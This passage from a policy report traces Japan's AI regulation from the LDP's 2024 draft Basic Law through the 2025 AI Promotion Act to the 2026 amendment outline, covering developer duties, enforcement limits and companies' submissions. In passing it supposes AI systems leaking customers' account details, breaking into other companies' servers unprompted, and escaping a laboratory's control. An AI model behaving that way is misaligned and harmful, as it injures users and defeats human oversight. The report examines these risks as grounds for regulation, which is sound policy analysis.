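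The proposal was widely understood to cover foreign developers. In February 2024, a Nikkei report named OpenAI as an example of a developer that would face the rules (Sugiyama and Komiya, *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*). By May, the government was considering rules for both domestic and foreign companies (Allan, 2024, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says*). The platform law is a precedent, since METI designated Amazon, Apple and Google under it in April 2021 (Digital Policy Alert, *Designation of Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google*). But those companies deal directly with large numbers of Japanese users and sellers, whereas the laboratory in this example reaches the public through another business.

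Once designated, the laboratory could probably rely on much of the testing and security work it already does. It would still need to know two things the drafters did not address: whether to test the model in Japanese, and who is responsible if the software company modifies the model and weakens a safeguard.

The laboratory would then send its regular report to the government or AISI. The state would publish its own assessment, but the draft left open whether the developer must also disclose information publicly. Disclosure would help the software company and its banks, which cannot examine the model themselves. It would also let independent researchers check the laboratory's statements and help people outside government judge whether the law was working. But it could expose trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers might exploit, and a laboratory that expected publication might report less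 frankly.

Suppose the model begins giving customers' account details to strangers. Officials could demand a report, but only once they knew about the incident. The Liberal Democratic Party volunteers included a general duty to share risk information but set no deadline for reporting an incident. The gap is surprising because the fear of learning too late was one of their main reasons for wanting a law.

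If the laboratory ignored a demand for correction, enforcement would be difficult. Japanese officials cannot inspect premises in another country without its consent, and a surcharge is hard to collect from a company with no assets in Japan. The outline includes no power to suspend the service or to stop the software company from using the model. Public criticism might persuade a large American developer with many Japanese customers to comply, but it would probably have little effect on a company that had stayed outside the Hiroshima AI Process and refused to share information.

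### Whether to regulate developers at all

The drafters also left open whether regulating the developers of foundation models was necessary and permissible. The same model can summarise emails or advise a doctor, so much of the risk depends on how people use it. Japan already regulates banks and hospitals, and it can enforce rules on them more easily than on a laboratory overseas.

But there are some precautions that only the developer can take. A bank can check how its product answers customers, but it cannot protect the model's weights from theft, and it may not know what dangerous abilities the developer found in testing. A flaw in one model can also affect every service built on it. These are good reasons to require developers to secure and test their models and disclose the models' limits. They are weaker reasons to require developers to tell users that AI is in use, because the software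 company and the banks control what customers see. A law limited to what only a developer can do would have fewer than seven duties and would be closer to the "minimum necessary" framework that the white paper recommended.

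## The case for lighter rules, the 2025 law and the 2026 plan to tighten it

The Japanese government discussed rules for high-risk AI developers in May 2024, but by November it was preparing a law that placed no duties on them. Parliament passed that law, the AI Promotion Act, in May 2025. Eighteen months later, a government panel proposed duties and penalties for a small group of AI services, covering a short list of dangers.

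### How the duties dropped out

In its May 2024 paper on AI regulation, the government's AI Strategy Team discussed developers of high-impact, high-risk AI in a separate section from the companies that provide or use such systems. It also discussed when hard law should apply. The government was therefore considering the LDP's distinction between a few powerful developers and everyone else.

The government then set up the AI Institutional Study Group under its AI Strategic Council, a panel of outside experts chaired by Yutaka Matsuo. According to the AI Strategic Council/AI Institutional Study Group's *Overviews of Interim Report*, the study group held seven meetings from July 2024 and interviewed 15 researchers, business operators and others. Three of the five people who wrote the draft Basic Law took part. The minutes of a joint meeting on 26 December, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨*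 (2024), list Jun Okada as a member of the council and Naoto Ikegai and Keiji Tonomura as members of the study group. Unlike the LDP team's guest list, the membership also included someone from a consumer body, the national association of consumer affairs advisers.

By then officials had chosen the kind of law they wanted. In November 2024 the Cabinet Office wrote an explanatory paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The bill's working title already included the word "promotion". Its planned parts were general provisions, basic measures, a national strategy, a headquarters to run that strategy and supplementary provisions, with none for developers' duties or penalties.

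The panels approved a draft of their interim report at the December meeting, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to submit a bill soon. Public consultation began the next day. The panels finalised the report at a meeting on 4 February 2025, and the minutes again list the three drafters. Each meeting lasted half an hour, so the members must have settled most of their differences elsewhere. The drafters' membership of the panels is not evidence that they had changed their minds about binding duties.

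The consultation came too late to affect the basic choice. According to the Cabinet Office, it drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations. About three-quarters of the organisations were Japanese, and the rest were foreign companies or their Japanese subsidiaries. The organisations included the electronics industry association JEITA, the AI Governance Association, newspaper publishers, record companies, the music copyright society JASRAC and the consumer advisers. These groups have very different interests in AI, and the totals do not show how many respondents wanted stricter rules.

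### The case for lighter rules

The panels wanted legal regulation only where the government could not expect businesses to act on their own. *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (Jiji Press, 2024) reported their warning that excessive regulation could hold back innovation. But the panels wanted a law that would let the government ask domestic and foreign companies for information when something serious went wrong. For infrastructure services, they preferred to rely on each industry's existing laws. They also recommended that the government keep reviewing the legal system after these first steps.

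One reason to accept this position is that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Act passed, Toshiko Takeya of the Komeito party asked in an upper house committee whether the bill would help to prevent AI-generated child pornography. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, cited the criminal code and the existing laws on child pornography and revenge pornography, according to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, a guide to parliamentary debates. He expected to use the new law's powers of inquiry and guidance for cases that those laws could not easily cover.

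Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters most when deciding which models to cover, because a threshold based on computing power soon goes out of date. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, while California and some other American states use 10²⁶. A member of the 2026 working group that prepared the amendment warned that capable models would come to need less computing power, and that the law would also need to measure what models can do. But companies would find it harder to test their own models' abilities against a legal standard, and another member feared that firms unsure whether the law covered them would become too cautious.

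Japan's weak position in AI adds to the case for lighter rules. Its companies and citizens used AI much less than those in the United States, and a foreign developer facing costly rules could launch its products in Japan later or not at all. If Japan could not enforce the rules abroad, they would mainly burden the domestic developers it was trying to help.

These are good arguments against a broad AI law, but the LDP team had not proposed one. Its volunteers' draft would have covered only designated developers and left the technical details to industry codes. Existing laws also have a gap that guidance cannot close. One member of the 2026 working group observed that industry laws mostly regulate the use of AI, so none applies while a company is developing a model or experimenting with it.

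The main disagreement is therefore over whether the developers of the most powerful models will cooperate voluntarily. The panels' own standard justifies binding rules if they will not.

### What the AI Promotion Act does

The AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. The Cabinet Office says Japan passed it because the country was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about the technology. The Act created a headquarters made up of the prime minister and all other ministers, and required them to adopt the AI Basic Plan.

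The 2025 law's provisions on risk are short. Under Article 7, businesses that use AI in their work must cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the state gathers information on AI, analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights, and gives businesses guidance and advice. Neither article has a penalty. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures.

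Kiuchi told parliament that the government would use Article 16 in cases where people's rights might be infringed. But the article refers to infringements that have occurred, and in October 2026 a member of the working group asked whether officials could demand a report when there was only a danger of harm. If they cannot, the Act does little to help prevent a major accident.

The Act left out the LDP team's most distinctive proposal, a framework for regulating models with extremely high risks. It gave Japan a command centre and a legal basis for asking questions, but it did not single out the developers of powerful models, require them to test or secure anything, or penalise those that ignored the state. The LDP still claimed in May 2026 that the proposals in its earlier white papers had been reliably turned into policy. A section of its new paper, the Liberal Democratic Party's AI White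 Paper 2.0, proposed moving from the strength of regulation to "the design of trust".

### Whether voluntary cooperation is enough

The government still relied on cooperation in June 2026. Its draft revision of the Basic Plan proposed working more closely with AI developers and foreign agencies on misuse, according to Japan Herald. On 28 October a working group under the government's AI strategy panel began reviewing the AI law.

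George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member group, which again included Ikegai, Okada and Tonomura. The other members were an AI researcher, the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting by saying that a simple choice between stronger and weaker regulation was no longer adequate, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), which draws on Cabinet Office papers. On 9 November Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an AI security conference hosted by the French government that Japan would go ahead with the review.

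Some members wanted to go further than the Act. One thought it might be time to require certain disclosures by law, since voluntary information gathering worked in some areas but not others. Members also raised emergency orders and immediate criminal penalties for cases involving public safety. Others warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law when privacy or industry rules could deal with it. The published summary does not name the speakers, so it is unclear which of these views came from the drafters.

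The most direct evidence on cooperation came in a working group's paper of 18 November. Some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The working group's paper did not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so the evidence is hard to weigh. A refusal by a leading laboratory would be a much stronger argument for a frontier law than a refusal by the maker of a minor image app.

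Even so, the volunteers predicted in 2024 that the government would struggle to get information without legal powers, and in at least some cases it did. This supports compulsory reporting more than compulsory safety measures, since a company may run its models safely and still dislike answering officials' questions. The working group justified the safety measures mainly by citing the growing danger of cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour since the start of 2026.

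### The 2026 amendment outline

At the working group's second meeting, on 11 November, officials divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specified and other risks. They saw a strong need for hard law only where a high-performance system posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The group's paper of 18 November developed this approach, and on 27 November the government presented the outline of a bill based on it.

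The specified risks are cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and serious disruption caused by unexpected AI behaviour. According to ITHome's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, providers would have to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or produce biological weapons, and prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. The reasons for legislation now included loss of control, which the 2024 white paper had mentioned in a single sentence.

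The amendment would apply to providers of AI services whose abilities could play a central part in causing such harm. It would cover foreign services if people in Japan used them "to a certain extent", which settles a question the volunteers had left open. Specialised services with little inherent risk could be exempt. The working group was also reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that only build another firm's AI into their products, if the law already required the original provider to make that AI safe.

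The penalties would be indirect. If a provider failed to stop its chatbot from helping with cyberattacks, the government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation, and penalise it only for disobeying the order. Providers would also face penalties for breaching their reporting duties. This is close to the narrower version of the volunteers' draft, which penalised breaches of orders and reporting duties.

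In October the government was considering a tougher approach, with fines for providers that neglected to prevent cyberattacks or defied inquiries or orders, according to iNews24's *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진* (2026), which cites the Yomiuri newspaper. The working group later decided that direct penalties for developing or using AI were inappropriate.

| | Draft Basic Law (2024) | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Amendment outline (2026) |
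|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Designated developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose | Government, researchers, businesses and the public, in general terms | Providers of high-performance AI services used to a certain extent in Japan |
| Duties | Seven, including testing, protecting weights and publishing limits | Businesses cooperate with government measures | Safety measures against specified severe risks |
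| Reporting | Regular compliance reports, and more after an incident | No mandatory reports | Reports of serious harm, and answers to government requests |
| State powers | Designation, review, demands for correction, inspection | Inquiries, guidance and advice | Requests for reports, recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | Surcharges and criminal penalties, with the trigger unclear | None | For breaches of reporting duties or orders |

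The outline requires less of companies than the draft Basic Law does. It omits the duties to tell users that AI is in use and to promote research on social risks, and it replaces regular reports with reports after serious harm or on request. It is clearer than the draft about foreign companies and when penalties apply.

Indirect penalties are fair to companies when nobody can say exactly which safeguards are sufficient, because a provider learns what the government wants before it faces punishment. They are less suited to sudden disasters, because a single attack could do enormous damage before officials finished writing a recommendation. The five provisions in the working group's paper did not include the emergency orders that members had discussed. The group did want the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm seemed likely, but this would help only if officials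 recognised the danger in time.

The focus on services also means that a laboratory that used a powerful model only internally would probably fall outside the law, even if the model escaped its control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no identifiable service provider. Members raised this problem at the first meeting, and the later paper did not clearly solve it.

The size of the penalties is also uncertain. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on a small technology site, Faisal (2026) reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen, about $628,000, and a maximum prison term of one year for individuals. Faisal adds that officials could inspect companies, publicly name those that disobeyed and designate providers by performance and number of users. Jiji Press and ITHome's reports on the outline do not mention these details. If the figure is right, the maximum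 fine would be below California's $1 million and far below the EU's 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A large AI company could easily afford it, so the threat to its reputation or to individual managers would probably matter more.

### What the companies wanted

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld the submissions of OpenAI and the Tokyo developer Sakana AI. Of the others, Anthropic, Google and SoftBank's language model developer SB Intuitions took different positions.

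Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by AI companies "insufficient" and supported clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers alone. Its proposed duties included reporting serious incidents and submitting a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same evaluations and reports, so that companies would not have to repeat the work for each government, and asked Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process. The law would probably cover Anthropic, an American laboratory, yet on regular reporting it asked for more than the working group proposed. It may have had commercial reasons, since a binding rule would require its competitors to do work that it was willing to do anyway.

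Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before releasing a product. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would reduce paperwork but leave officials without information about near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to all businesses, whatever their size or nationality and whether or not they released their models' weights.

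SB Intuitions was mainly concerned about reporting and fair competition. It asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also warned that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if the rules were less effective against services provided from abroad.

The working group accepted much of this. It promised to align Japanese rules with foreign ones, protect confidential technology and avoid duplicate procedures, and it included foreign services in its proposal. But it did not explain how Japan would enforce an order against a company with no presence in the country. An earlier ITHome summary of Kyodo's reporting said officials still had to decide which businesses in the AI supply chain to regulate and how to protect Japanese users of American models.

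Shiozaki also spoke at the working group's meeting on 27 November, when the government had outlined the bill but not finished it. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the government wanted to complete the bill early and submit it to parliament. Faisal expected it to do so in the ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Before then, officials had to set the performance threshold and decide how many Japanese users a foreign service must have for the law to cover it.
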